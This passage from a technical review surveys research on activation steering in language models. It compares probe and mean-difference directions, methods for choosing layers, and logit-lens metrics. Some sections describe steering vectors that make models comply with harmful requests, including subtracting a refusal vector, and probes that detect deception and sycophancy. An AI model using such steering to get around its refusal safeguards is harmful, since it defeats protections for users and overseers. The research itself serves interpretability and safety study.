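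Vector length and steering strength alone were much less useful. For mean-difference vectors, a classifier using only these two features scored 0.68 to 0.78 on familiar concepts but 0.52 to 0.64 on new ones. Features describing how the activations changed did about as well on new concepts as the full set. These results support the suspicion that raw vector length is a poor guide to steering in generated text. The features did not include normalised metrics such as d′.

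Fan and colleagues used the method to rank steering strengths for each prompt, then generated full responses only for the highest-ranked ones. Trying up to 20 strengths in this order achieved about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating about 11% as many tokens.

But this method is no longer a dataset check, because it requires a finished vector, a chosen strength, a real prompt and a steered model. The classifier was also trained on many steered responses that a judge had already labelled. The method can predict success on one prompt and failure on another for the same vector, whereas a dataset check gives one number per vector. It doesn't identify which training pairs to fix. Its accuracy probably comes from measuring how later layers respond to the vector, which activations from unsteered text cannot show directly.

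### From chat to agents

A vector that works in chat may have a stronger or weaker effect in another setting. *Present but Rescaled* (Pinto, 2026) studied vectors that make models comply with harmful requests. Each request appeared once as a chat message and once as a task for an agent, which writes out its reasoning and calls a tool before it answers. The effect in the agent was 2.00 times the effect in chat for Gemma 2 9B, 1.41 times for Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.43 times for Yi 1.5 9B.

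In the three models where Pinto measured it, the vector's trace in later layers was 0.83 to 1.16 times as strong in the agent as in chat. The vector was therefore still present in the agent, but the same steering affected behaviour differently. However, the chat prompt included an instruction to comply that the agent prompt lacked, so the agent format may not have caused the whole difference.

In a revised version of the paper, Pinto shows that these ratios depend on the steering strength, and instead compares the strength at which the response curve reaches its midpoint. This strength was higher in the agent than in chat only for Llama 3.1 8B, and lower for the other models with usable results. Under a stricter rule for including strengths, the confidence interval for Llama's increase contains zero.

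Pinto also tried to predict this shift from measurements made before the model generates any text. One predictor ranked the first models perfectly, so Pinto registered a forecast for a new model, Gemma 3 12B, before testing it. Pinto predicted a shift toward higher strengths that would be larger, relative to the model's activations, than in any earlier model. When tested, the model shifted toward lower strengths.

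Logit-lens accuracy did no better. Across four models, its average error was 68.8 units of steering strength, compared with 9.4 for guessing the average shift. Pinto points out that the metric was designed to predict steering within one setting, so this result is not evidence against using it that way. A measure of how sensitive the model is to small perturbations had an average error of 3.0, but four models are too few to rely on it.

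Pinto had not yet tested d′ or directional agreement. The vector and its training data are the same in chat and in the agent, so a metric computed from that data has the same value for both and cannot explain why the effect changes. It could at most explain why the change is larger in some models than in others. With four models, even if the metric ranked them perfectly by the size of the change, the p-value would be 0.083. Pinto therefore recommends measuring the effect at a range of strengths, both where the developer calibrated the vector and where they will use it.

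## Whether the best probe direction is the best steering direction

Developers sometimes save work by reusing an accurate probe's direction as a steering vector. But the direction that best separates positive from negative examples can steer poorly. An accurate probe gives little weight to directions in which examples within each class vary a lot, even if the behaviour depends on them.

### The discriminant and the mean difference

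Let Δμ be the mean difference, and suppose that the activations in both classes vary around their averages with the same covariance matrix Σ. If a probe gives each activation h the score wᵀh, the average scores of the two classes differ by wᵀΔμ, and the scores within each class have variance wᵀΣw. The squared discriminability index along w is therefore

d′² = (wᵀΔμ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

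Σw = [(wᵀΣw) / (wᵀΔμ)] Δμ

The factor in square brackets is a single number, which changes only the length of w. The best direction is therefore

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

This direction is called the Fisher discriminant. If the activations in each class are also normally distributed, no other score has a higher AUROC. The discriminant points the same way as Δμ if the activations vary equally in all directions, but otherwise it usually doesn't.

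For example, suppose activations have two entries, with Δμ = (1, 1) and Σ = diag(1, 9). The class averages differ by 1 in both entries, but the standard deviation within each class is 1 for the first entry and 3 for the second. The discriminant is (1, 1/9), which gives the noisier second entry one-ninth the weight of the first.

| Direction | Gap between average scores | Standard deviation within a class | d′ | AUROC |
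|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminant (1, 1/9) | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.77 |
| Mean difference (1, 1) | 2.00 | 3.16 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The discriminant is the better probe, but its cosine similarity with Δμ is only 0.78, so a push of length 1 along it moves an activation 0.78 units along Δμ. Nearly all of the push goes into the first entry, although the classes differ equally in both. The noise makes the second entry hard to read but no less important for steering.

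A discriminant can give weight to an entry whose mean is the same in both classes. Suppose Δμ = (1, 0), both entries have variance 1, and their correlation within each class is 0.9. The discriminant is then proportional to (1, −0.9). Subtracting 0.9 times the second entry removes noise that the two entries share, which raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.95. Steering along this direction would lower the second entry, even though the classes do not differ in it.

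Sadeghi and Becker point out that multiplying the discriminant by the covariance of all the activations, both classes together, gives a vector parallel to Δμ. In the first example, with equal class sizes, the product is (1.28, 1.28). So a good probe contains information about the mean difference, but its weights are not that difference.

None of this proves that the mean difference Δμ steers well, because the effect of steering also depends on how later layers respond. The calculation favours Δμ only if the behaviour responds mainly to movement along that direction.

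### How far trained classifiers depart from the mean difference

Logistic regression finds the same direction as the linear discriminant when it has unlimited data from two normally distributed classes that share a covariance matrix. In practice, the direction also depends on the training procedure. Im and Li show that the first training step from zero weights is approximately along the difference between the class means, but later steps can move the weights away from that direction.

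The two directions can also be nearly the same. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares them layer by layer in a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, their average cosine similarity was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the positive and negative activations overlapped more. A developer can compute this similarity in seconds, and if it is close to 1, the choice between the two directions hardly matters.

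Im and Li also compared the two kinds of vector on seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. On multiple-choice questions, the mean difference worked better for every behaviour, giving the target answer an average probability of 71%, compared with 56% for the classifier direction. In free text, the mean difference had the larger effect for four behaviours and the classifier direction for three. For corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, GPT-4's ratings of the text differed by 7.58 points between adding and subtracting the classifier direction, and by 2.28 points for the mean difference.

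These results partly reflect the length of the vectors. In the corrigibility data, the two vectors pointed in similar directions, but the classifier's was much shorter. Im and Li tuned the steering strength for the multiple-choice questions but capped it at 3, which may have been too low for the short vectors. In free text, they used a strength of 1 for both. A fair comparison of directions has to control how much each one disturbs the model.

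### Fourteen directions at the same side effect

Sadeghi and Becker made such a comparison in November 2026. They built a family of directions that runs from near the discriminant to the mean difference:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix, and each direction has length 1. The covariance has a large influence when λ is small, and w_λ turns towards Δμ as λ grows. The added term is also needed in practice, because Σ has no inverse when there are fewer examples than activation entries. Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in units of τ, the average variance per entry. In the example with Σ = diag(1, 9), τ is 5, and setting λ = τ gives a direction proportional to (1, 0.43), with an AUROC of 0.73 and a cosine similarity of 0.93 with Δμ.

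They tested 14 directions on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, at a layer slightly before the middle of each model. For truthfulness, they computed the directions on half of the TruthfulQA questions and used the other half to measure how much steering raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews. They gave the model the first 24 words of a review, followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured how much steering changed the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

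Sadeghi and Becker measured the side effect as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without steering, on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences. For each model and concept, they chose a small fixed level of side effect, equal to that of a mild push along Δμ. They then compared all directions, each at the strength that produced exactly this level, so no direction could rank higher simply by disturbing the model more.

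In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe was at or near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out examples. The mean difference, Δμ, had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best much closer to Δμ, at λ between 10τ and 316τ. The table gives the steering effect at λ = τ as a percentage of the effect of Δμ, first in the main experiment and then in a control where the probe and the steering used matching texts.

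| Concept | Model | Best probe's AUROC | Effect at λ = τ | Effect with matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.960 | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.981 | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | 100% | 54% |

In the main experiment, the near-optimal probe direction for truthfulness had 21% to 64% of the effect of the mean difference (Δμ). A simple formula accounts for most of this loss. If only movement along Δμ matters, a direction's relative effect should equal its cosine similarity with Δμ, multiplied by the steering strength the budget allows for it relative to Δμ. Directions at the probe end had cosine similarities of 0.25 to 0.46 and allowed 1.3 to 1.5 times the steering strength. Predicted and measured effects correlated at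 0.91 to 1.00 across the 14 directions. The formula was least accurate for Gemma, whose mean difference has a large component that helps with neither detection nor steering.

### The sentiment exception

Sentiment at first seemed to contradict the pattern. The best probe direction steered about as well as the mean difference, Δμ (99% to 111% of its effect), and directions between the two steered better than either. When Sadeghi and Becker chose the best direction on one set of reviews and tested it on another, it steered 27% to 56% better than Δμ.

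But the probe's input was up to 120 words of each review, whereas the steering prompts contained only 24 words and the added phrase. In the control, Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts. The direction at λ = τ then had only 22% to 54% of the effect of Δμ. The advantage of intermediate directions disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. Much of the exception therefore came from computing Δμ on one kind of text and steering on another.

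The same control, which removed an instruction from the steering prompt, produced a new exception for truthfulness in Gemma. The effect of the mean difference Δμ fell from 0.56 to 0.19. The direction at λ = τ now steered 30% better than Δμ, mainly because of this drop. The best steering direction was still closer to Δμ than the best probe was, as in all the other combinations.

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment at ten depths for both concepts in all three models, and this ordering also held in 59 of the 60 combinations. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer at all. The exact position of the best steering direction was much less stable and changed with the layer, the texts and how the vector was applied. A developer can therefore expect that the best probe direction will not be the best steering direction, but cannot assume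 that the mean difference will be.

How much is lost also depends on the concept. In a third experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. They looked at uncertain errors, which are wrong answers that the model rarely repeated when asked again. At the same level of side effects, the mean difference turned 44%, 30% and 18% of these into abstentions in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, while the probe direction turned 32%, 28% and 18%. Reusing the probe direction would therefore have made almost no difference in Qwen and Gemma.

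A developer can also use the probe direction to decide when to steer and the mean difference direction to steer. Sadeghi and Becker tried this by steering only on questions that the probe flagged. For the same number of correct answers lost, the models abstained on more uncertain errors than with steering on every question: 29% instead of 25% in Llama, 25% instead of 12% in Qwen, and 17% instead of 15% in Gemma. Flagging questions by the model's uncertainty about its first answer token worked better than the probe in some models and worse in others, so a probe may not be needed.

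The main limitation is that these directions come from a formula, while most probes are trained classifiers. The truthfulness directions were also tested only on questions from TruthfulQA, the dataset used to compute them.

### Three behaviours with trained probes

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested trained probes in October 2026. They used a single model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and three behaviours:

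- **Deception.** The training texts contain 306 true facts, each after a system prompt that describes either an honest or a deceptive assistant. The probe reads only the fact, without its last five words, so the tokens it reads are identical in both versions.
- **High-stakes awareness.** The training texts are user messages about serious or minor situations, with 1,500 of each.
- **Sycophancy.** A professor states a belief and asks for the assistant's view. The sycophantic reply agrees with a false belief, and the candid reply gives the true answer.

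They computed directions by mean difference and by logistic regression. Each text has many tokens, so they also compared three ways of combining them: using only the last token, averaging over all tokens, and learning a weight for each token (attention). The table shows the AUROC of the five resulting probes, first on held-out texts from the training source and then on new datasets.

| Probe | Deception: held-out / AI Liar / Roleplaying | High stakes: held-out / real chats | Sycophancy: held-out / arithmetic |
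|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, last token | 0.948 / 0.959 / 0.669 | 0.885 / 0.687 | 0.976 / 0.879 |
| Mean difference, average | 1.000 / 0.992 / 0.654 | 0.962 / 0.737 | 0.928 / 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.996 / 0.818 / 0.554 | 0.968 / 0.686 | 0.975 / 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, average | 1.000 / 0.974 / 0.706 | 0.993 / 0.774 | 0.970 / 0.825 |
| Logistic regression, attention | 1.000 / 0.989 / 0.657 | 0.996 / 0.755 | 0.974 / 0.861 |

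On new data, logistic regression with averaging detected high-stakes situations best. It also detected deception best when Bajwa and Poesio pooled the two new datasets, but 742 of the 796 pooled examples come from Roleplaying. The averaged mean difference was slightly better on AI Liar, which resembles the training data because its honest and deceptive versions differ only in the system prompt.

The AUROC fell most where the format changed. In Roleplaying, the deceptive and honest answers have different wording, and even the best probe's AUROC dropped from 1.000 to 0.706. On real chats, the AUROC of every high-stakes probe fell by 0.20 to 0.28. The drops were smaller on the arithmetic questions, which use the same template as the sycophancy training data.

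### Which direction steered

Bajwa and Poesio steered with three of the five directions, leaving out the two from the last token. They first used a yes/no readout. The model reads a transcript without the behaviour, the researchers steer only the transcript's tokens, and the model then answers whether the behaviour is present. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the answer moved all the way to what the model normally gives for transcripts with the behaviour. These are the scores at the highest steering strength:

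| Test data | Mean difference | Logistic regression, average | Logistic regression, attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, held-out | 1.53 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Deception, AI Liar | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| Deception, Roleplaying | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| High stakes, held-out | 1.57 | 1.39 | 1.54 |
| High stakes, real chats | 1.34 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Sycophancy, held-out | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | 0.40 | within 0.07 of 0 | 0.77 |

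For deception and high stakes, logistic regression detected best and the mean difference steered best, in line with Sadeghi and Becker's results. But for sycophancy, the mean difference at the last token detected best and the attention version of logistic regression steered best.

The data probably explain much of this reversal. The replies follow a template, and a sycophantic reply differs from a candid one mainly in its final word. Averaging over all tokens mixes this word with many uninformative ones, which weakens both averaged directions. The attention probe can learn to give the informative word more weight, and in one example it gave that word 38% of the weight. The last-token mean difference would also have avoided the problem, but Bajwa and Poesio never steered with it. Their result therefore does not show that logistic regression is better than the mean difference for steering sycophancy.

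The sycophancy probes may also detect agreement in general. Among the candid training replies, 29% agree with a belief that happens to be true. A probe that detected only agreement would score a sycophantic reply the same as these 29% and above the other 71%, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 ≈ 0.86. If the arithmetic data have the same mix, only two of the five probes do better on them than such a probe would, and only one by more than 0.01. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not test whether the probes can tell sycophantic agreement from honest agreement.

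The way they set the steering strength may have favoured the mean difference, Δμ. They scaled each direction so that a strength of 1 moves the average negative activation to the positive average. For any direction other than Δμ, the two can match only in their position along that direction. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to Δμ therefore produces a shift half as long as Δμ, which covers only a quarter of the distance along Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker's budget had the opposite effect, because it allowed larger shifts along the probe directions than along the mean difference.

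Detection and steering also used different layers. Detection worked best at layer 12 for deception, 20 for high stakes and 19 for sycophancy, while the researchers steered at layers 11–15 for deception and 6–10 for the other two. They chose all of these layers using the mean difference, which may have given it a further advantage.

### When the readout moved but the text did not

Bajwa and Poesio also had the steered model write replies, which Claude Haiku 4.5 rated from 1 to 10 for the behaviour and for coherence. Each condition had 24 replies, and the researchers did not check the ratings against human judgments.

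The ratings agreed with the readout only for high stakes on held-out data. There, the mean difference raised the average rating from 4.08 to 7.54, while either version of logistic regression raised it to about 5.3. On real chats, the same vector moved the readout by 1.34, more than the full distance, but the rating rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. On Roleplaying, the readout moved by 0.35, but the deception rating stayed at 6.71. For sycophancy on held-out data, the attention direction moved the readout by 0.81 and the rating by only 0.09.

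Steering with the mean difference for sycophancy at a strength of 1 lowered the readout by 0.53 on held-out data but raised the rating from 1.08 to 9.71. Coherence fell from 8.58 to 2.88, so the high rating may partly reflect damaged text. The pattern was the same on arithmetic.

The readout measures how steering changes the model's judgment of a transcript, which is closer to detection than to behaviour. The mean difference steers deception better by this measure, but changes in the readout did not carry over to the model's own replies. Only the high-stakes result on held-out data is direct evidence for a developer who wants to change what the model writes.

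### Errors that steering did not correct

The experiments so far compare directions that steer at least somewhat. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) describes a case where a probe could detect a signal, but steering along a fixed direction could not use it to correct the model.

Liu had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer 10,178 medical exam questions ten times each. On some questions, the model was right at least six times but not every time. Liu calls the wrong answers to these questions "overthinking" errors, although the label describes only this pattern and not its cause. These errors seemed good candidates for steering because the model usually answered the questions correctly.

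A linear probe on the activation at the end of a wrong answer correctly classified 71.6% of errors as overthinking or not. Always guessing the more common class would have scored 66.7%, so the signal was reliable but weak. The probe found only 34% of the overthinking errors. A second probe scored 81.5% at distinguishing overthinking errors from correct answers.

Liu then tried 29 ways of steering with fixed directions on 1,273 new questions. The model answered about 65% of them correctly without steering. The methods included mean differences, probe directions, pushes at several layers, and vectors taken from the end of the question. None reliably improved accuracy. Steering with the stronger probe's direction raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and lowered it by 3.8 points at twice the strength. The direction shared by all types of error lowered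 accuracy by 12.1 points. A single test could easily have missed a gain of 2 points, but the 29 tests together would have detected a large one.

The probe's confidence on a question also did not predict whether steering would help on that question (r = −0.002). Weak steering cannot explain this, because in the conditions Liu examined closely, steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers, mostly from correct to wrong. The same code also worked for steering refusal, where it raised the number of refusals on 50 borderline prompts from 4 to 9.

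Liu favors the explanation that the overthinking direction overlaps with directions the model needs to answer correctly. Removing the overthinking direction from the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect, which supports this explanation. Liu also proposes checking a vector before steering by computing an overlap score, which is the share of the vector that does not lie along the direction common to all error types. The score was 0.12 for overthinking and 0.999 for refusal. But a high score cannot show that a vector will steer the model, because almost any direction unrelated to medical errors, including a random one, would score close to 1.

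Steering that depends on the activation did somewhat better than adding a fixed vector. Liu trained a small neural network to move overthinking activations towards the average correct one, and accuracy rose from 66.8% to 69.7% (p = 0.025). The network changed 140 wrong answers to right ones and 104 right answers to wrong ones. Part of the problem with a fixed vector may therefore be that it applies the same change to every question.

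Two other experiments also found a difference between what is useful for reading activations and what is useful for steering. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear map recovered the truth from the activations with perfect accuracy, but pushing the activations along the fitted direction by up to 8.6% of their typical length had no consistent effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a true/false probe into sparse autoencoder features and removed some of them from the model. The model's behaviour flipped in 17.6% of cases when the removed features were chosen partly for how active they were, nearly three times as often as when the features most closely aligned with the probe were removed.

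A probe that fails as a steering vector can still be useful. Liu trained another probe to predict whether a finished answer was correct. Its AUROC on the new questions was 0.610, compared with 0.569 for the best simple measure of the model's uncertainty. Keeping only the probe's top-rated 60% of answers raised accuracy by 5.5 points, to 72.3%, without changing any activations.

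## Choosing the layer

A contrastive dataset produces a different steering vector at each layer of a model, and steering may work at one layer and do nothing at another. Developers choose the layer by a rule of thumb, by a metric computed from activations, or by steering at many layers and comparing the results.

### The usual rules

| Rule | Work required | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the network | None | Behaviours are easiest to change at about the same depth in every model |
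| Peak of probe accuracy | Training one classifier per layer | The layer where a probe reads the behaviour best is also the best place to change it |
| Window of layers | Averaging a measure over neighbouring layers | Neighbouring layers respond similarly |
| Sweep | Steering and scoring outputs at every layer, often at several strengths | The validation questions resemble those in later use |

The middle layer is a reasonable guess for some models. Raj found the best layer for seven behaviours in four models of similar size. Three of the models have 32 layers, and the best layer was 11 to 13 in Llama 2, 12 to 16 in Llama 3.1 and 13 to 15 in Mistral. In Qwen 2.5, which has 28 layers, it was 17 to 19, about two-thirds of the way through.

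To find these layers, Raj steered at every layer with strengths of −1 and 1, picked the layer with the strongest response, and then tried eight nonzero strengths in a nine-layer window around it. For a 32-layer model, this takes at most 136 steered runs per behaviour, compared with 256 for trying all eight strengths at every layer.

A full sweep still finds only one layer for all inputs, as does any metric that gives one layer per dataset. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) compared the sweep's layer with the best layer for each question, using 13 of the datasets from Tan and colleagues. The two were on average 3.8 layers apart in Llama 2 7B Chat and 6.5 in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Using the best layer for each question would have raised steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen, but this is an upper limit because it requires knowing the results in advance. A small network that predicted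 the layer from the question achieved part of the gain.

Rules based on probes or separation choose layers without testing how well steering works at each one. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025), for example, uses each layer's vector as a classifier on the dataset it came from, and steers only at layers where the F1 score exceeds 0.7. Such a rule works only if vectors that classify well also steer well.

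### The logit lens

The logit lens offers another way to examine a layer without steering. The researcher who writes as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. A model normally applies its output matrix only after the last layer, but activations have the same number of entries at every layer, so a researcher can apply the matrix earlier:

1. Run the model on a prompt with a known one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of".
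2. Take the activation after layer ℓ.
3. Apply the model's final normalisation and output matrix to it, which gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Check whether the correct token, "France", has the highest logit.

Logit-lens accuracy at layer ℓ is the share of prompts that pass this check:

A(ℓ) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1{argmax W·norm(hᵢ,ℓ) = tᵢ}

Here W is the output matrix, hᵢ,ℓ is the activation for prompt i, and tᵢ is the correct token. This calculation requires no training. Gemma 2 2B's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so chance accuracy is practically zero.

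*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, April 2026) proposed this accuracy as a predictor of steering success. Its full profile of a layer also includes two measures intended to explain why steering fails.

The first addition is the probe gap. Billa trains a small nonlinear network to correct the activation before it goes through the output matrix, then subtracts the logit-lens accuracy from the accuracy after correction. A large gap suggests that the layer contains the answer in a form the output matrix cannot use directly. For geography questions in Gemma 2 2B, accuracy was 100% with the correction and 28% with the logit lens alone, a gap of 72 points. However, the model itself answers only 60% of these questions correctly, so the network may have learned some of the answers during training instead of extracting them from the activations.

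The other measure is perturbation sensitivity. Billa adds ten random pushes to the activation, each 1% as long as the activation itself, and averages how much the final logits change per unit of push:

S(ℓ) = (1/10) Σₖ ‖f(h + sεₖ) − f(h)‖ / s

The function f is the rest of the model, s is the length of the push, and each εₖ is a random direction of length 1. If sensitivity is high, later layers amplify small disturbances, and a steering vector may have unpredictable effects.

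### Which layer to steer

Billa tested the profile on five kinds of question: arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the days of the week, word changes such as opposites, and analogies. For arithmetic, the target answer was "9". The steering vector was the average activation on 74 prompts with that answer minus the average on 546 others. Billa added the vector to the activations on the other prompts and measured how much the probability of "9" rose.

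In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers numbered from 0, logit-lens accuracy was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering effects followed a similar pattern. Their Spearman correlation with logit-lens accuracy across layers was 0.72 to 0.87 for the five kinds of question. Billa gives a range of 0.63 to 0.92 across models.

Logit-lens accuracy and the steering effect both rise towards the end of the network, so even the layer number would correlate with the steering effect. Across all five kinds of question, the correlation between accuracy and steering effect was 0.78, and it fell to 0.51 after controlling for layer number. For geography alone, the partial correlation was 0.37 and not statistically significant. The control removes only a straight-line trend, but both quantities stay near zero and then jump, so some of the remaining correlation may come from depth.

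Perturbation sensitivity correlated with steering at −0.73 to −0.99, more strongly than logit-lens accuracy did for three of the five kinds of question. Like logit-lens accuracy, it changes with depth, so it has the same problem. For arithmetic, it fell from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24.

A comparison with a fixed layer shows how little the metric added. The table gives the rise in the target answer's probability at the layer that each method chose in Gemma 2 2B:

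| Questions | Best layer found by sweep | Highest logit-lens accuracy | Always layer 24 | Best trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | not reported |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | not reported |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Always steering at layer 24, the second-to-last, gave the same result as using the metric for three kinds of question. The metric did better only on arithmetic and geography, where layer 24 still gave at least 79% of the best effect. The results for word changes and analogies are also unreliable, because their vectors came from only four and three target prompts, respectively.

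The geography result depends on excluding the last layer, which Billa does because the logit lens often behaves oddly there. When Billa included that layer, the metric selected it, although steering there had only 0.1% of the best effect.

Using a tuned lens did not help either. This kind of lens adds a learned correction at each layer, so that the answer becomes readable earlier. In Gemma, choosing the layer with a tuned lens gave the best result for geography but only 8% of the best effect for analogies, 47% for sequences, and a slightly negative effect for arithmetic. Billa attributes this to the fact that steering has to work through the model's own output matrix, which the uncorrected lens also uses.

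### Which concepts can be steered

Billa also found that, across the original kinds of question, the highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer did not predict how well a concept could be steered (ρ = 0.18, p = 0.54). The kinds of question differ in the number of possible answers, the number of target prompts and the format, and any of these differences could hide a relation.

To remove those differences, Billa built 25 families of prompts with two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia and metal or wood. Each answer had about 22 items, written into four templates. Across the 24 families with a steering result, peak accuracy correlated with the largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91 in five models from the Pythia, Gemma, Qwen and Llama series. Accuracy in a small model also predicted steering effects in a larger one, with a correlation of 0.85 between Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B,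 so a developer could screen concepts with less compute.

Part of this correlation is a floor effect. If the correct token never has the highest logit before the end of the network, steering towards it usually fails, and having many such families produces a high correlation regardless of the pattern among the other families. Among families with a peak accuracy above 0.1, the correlation stayed at 0.84 to 0.93 in the two Qwen models and Llama 3.1 8B, but fell to 0.52 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.50 in Pythia 2.8B. The Gemma figure comes from only 12 families, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.08 to 0.84.

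The individual results for Gemma suggest that the metric is better at ruling concepts out than at ranking the rest. In the eight families with a peak below 0.05 and a steering result, steering raised the target's probability by at most 0.008. In the 12 families with a peak above 0.1, the increase ranged from 0.006 to 0.198. Billa recommends giving up below 0.05 and going ahead above 0.1, but set these thresholds partly using this model.

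Parity is the clearest exception. Its peak accuracy was 0.27, yet steering towards "odd" had almost no effect. Passing the steering vector itself through the output matrix shows why, as more than 13,000 other tokens gained more from it than "odd" did. For continents, the target token had the third-largest gain. Near the end of the network, adding a vector to the activation has roughly the same effect as adding its projected logits to the output, so this ranking is a direct check on which tokens the vector promotes.

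Billa also lists gender as an exception. The model already gave "she" a probability of about 0.4, which left less room for an increase. But the paper reports two different steering effects for this family, 0.012 in the discussion and 0.151 in the full list. The larger value would be the third-highest of all the families, so gender would not be an exception.

### From single tokens to longer text

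These tests concern only the next token, and the best layers in Gemma 2 2B were 22 to 24 of 26. The behaviours Raj studied were easiest to steer at much earlier layers. A vector can raise the logit of "France" shortly before the output, but a change in attitude probably has to influence more of the computation that follows.

Steering at a late layer can also damage the text. In a test of sparse autoencoder features, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that responses lost coherence when a 2-billion-parameter model was steered 92% of the way through its layers. Steering strength scaled with the length of the activation vectors, which were about 2.5 times as long there as two layers earlier, so weaker steering might have avoided the problem.

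*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch for emotions in Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B, a 28-layer model that processes text, audio and images. The word for the target emotion typically entered the 50 highest logit-lens tokens at layer 23, but steering the generated text worked best around layer 20. At layer 27, steering towards joy did no better than adding a random vector. Choosing the layer where the word is easiest to read would therefore have meant steering too late.

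Billa's example with longer text steers refusal in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. Subtracting a refusal vector at layer 13 made the model comply with harmful requests, while subtracting it at layer 0 changed nothing. Refusal has no single correct token, so instead of logit-lens accuracy, Billa measured how well the vector separated harmful from harmless prompts. This separation correlated with the steering effect at 0.945 over the eight layers tested. The result supports using a separation metric, but it does not show whether the logit lens works for behaviours.

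### Probe accuracy across layers

A trained probe was much less useful to Billa for choosing where to steer. The probe, a logistic regression, classified more than 93% of prompts correctly at every layer, including layer 0, although steering at early layers had no effect. The activations have 2,304 entries, so a classifier can nearly always separate a few hundred prompts, as in Braun's experiments. Unequal groups may also have raised the accuracy. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer "November", so always predicting "not November" would be right 98% of the time.

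Wang and colleagues compared probes with steering at each layer of three models. The probes had to recognise five emotions, and an external classifier rated the emotion in the steered text.

| Model | Layers | Best probe layer | Best steering layer | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

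The probe peaks were 7 to 10 layers away from the steering peaks. One likely reason is that information stays in the residual stream after the model has used it. A probe can still detect the emotion near the end, when too few layers remain for steering to change the response. In Qwen, probe accuracy had reached 95% of its maximum by layer 20, so the first layer with near-maximum accuracy would have been a better choice than the layer with the highest accuracy. This rule would not have worked in MiniCPM, where the probe peaked before steering did.

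The correlations are moderate, so probe accuracy was somewhat useful. Wang and colleagues set a correlation below 0.30 as one of two criteria for a mismatch, but none of the models met it, and they relied on the distance between the peaks instead. Their probes also had a harder task than usual, because they were trained on audio or images and then had to classify text. A probe trained on text might peak at a different layer. The steering peak for MiniCPM is also uncertain, since steering it towards joy at four layers together had no clear effect.

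A September 2026 speech recognition experiment produced both a complete mismatch and a close match. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) trained probes to identify speakers' sex, age group and accent at each layer of three models. They then steered recordings from a group with more transcription errors towards a group with fewer, and measured the change in word error rate.

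Probe accuracy could help researchers find the best layer to steer in some settings but point them to the wrong layer in others, depending on the model, the attribute and how they built the vector. For speaker sex in Whisper, the correlation between probe accuracy and steering benefit was 0.004, and the probe worked best at layer 9 while steering worked best at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layers were 13 for the probe and 12 for steering. Two other settings gave correlations of −0.29 and 0.51.

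Low correlations are easy to explain here because the outcome was transcription error, not the attribute that the probe detected. Making a recording look more like a different speaker does not necessarily make it easier to transcribe. With one vector in Wav2Vec2, the share of male speakers classified as female by the next layer's probe rose from 8% to almost 100%, but the error rate also rose, by 0.12 percentage points. The benefits were also small, below 0.7 percentage points in all 22 settings that Bourrel and colleagues reran. They chose these settings after an exploratory search and did not test random vectors, so differences between layers could partly be noise.

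### What a window can hide

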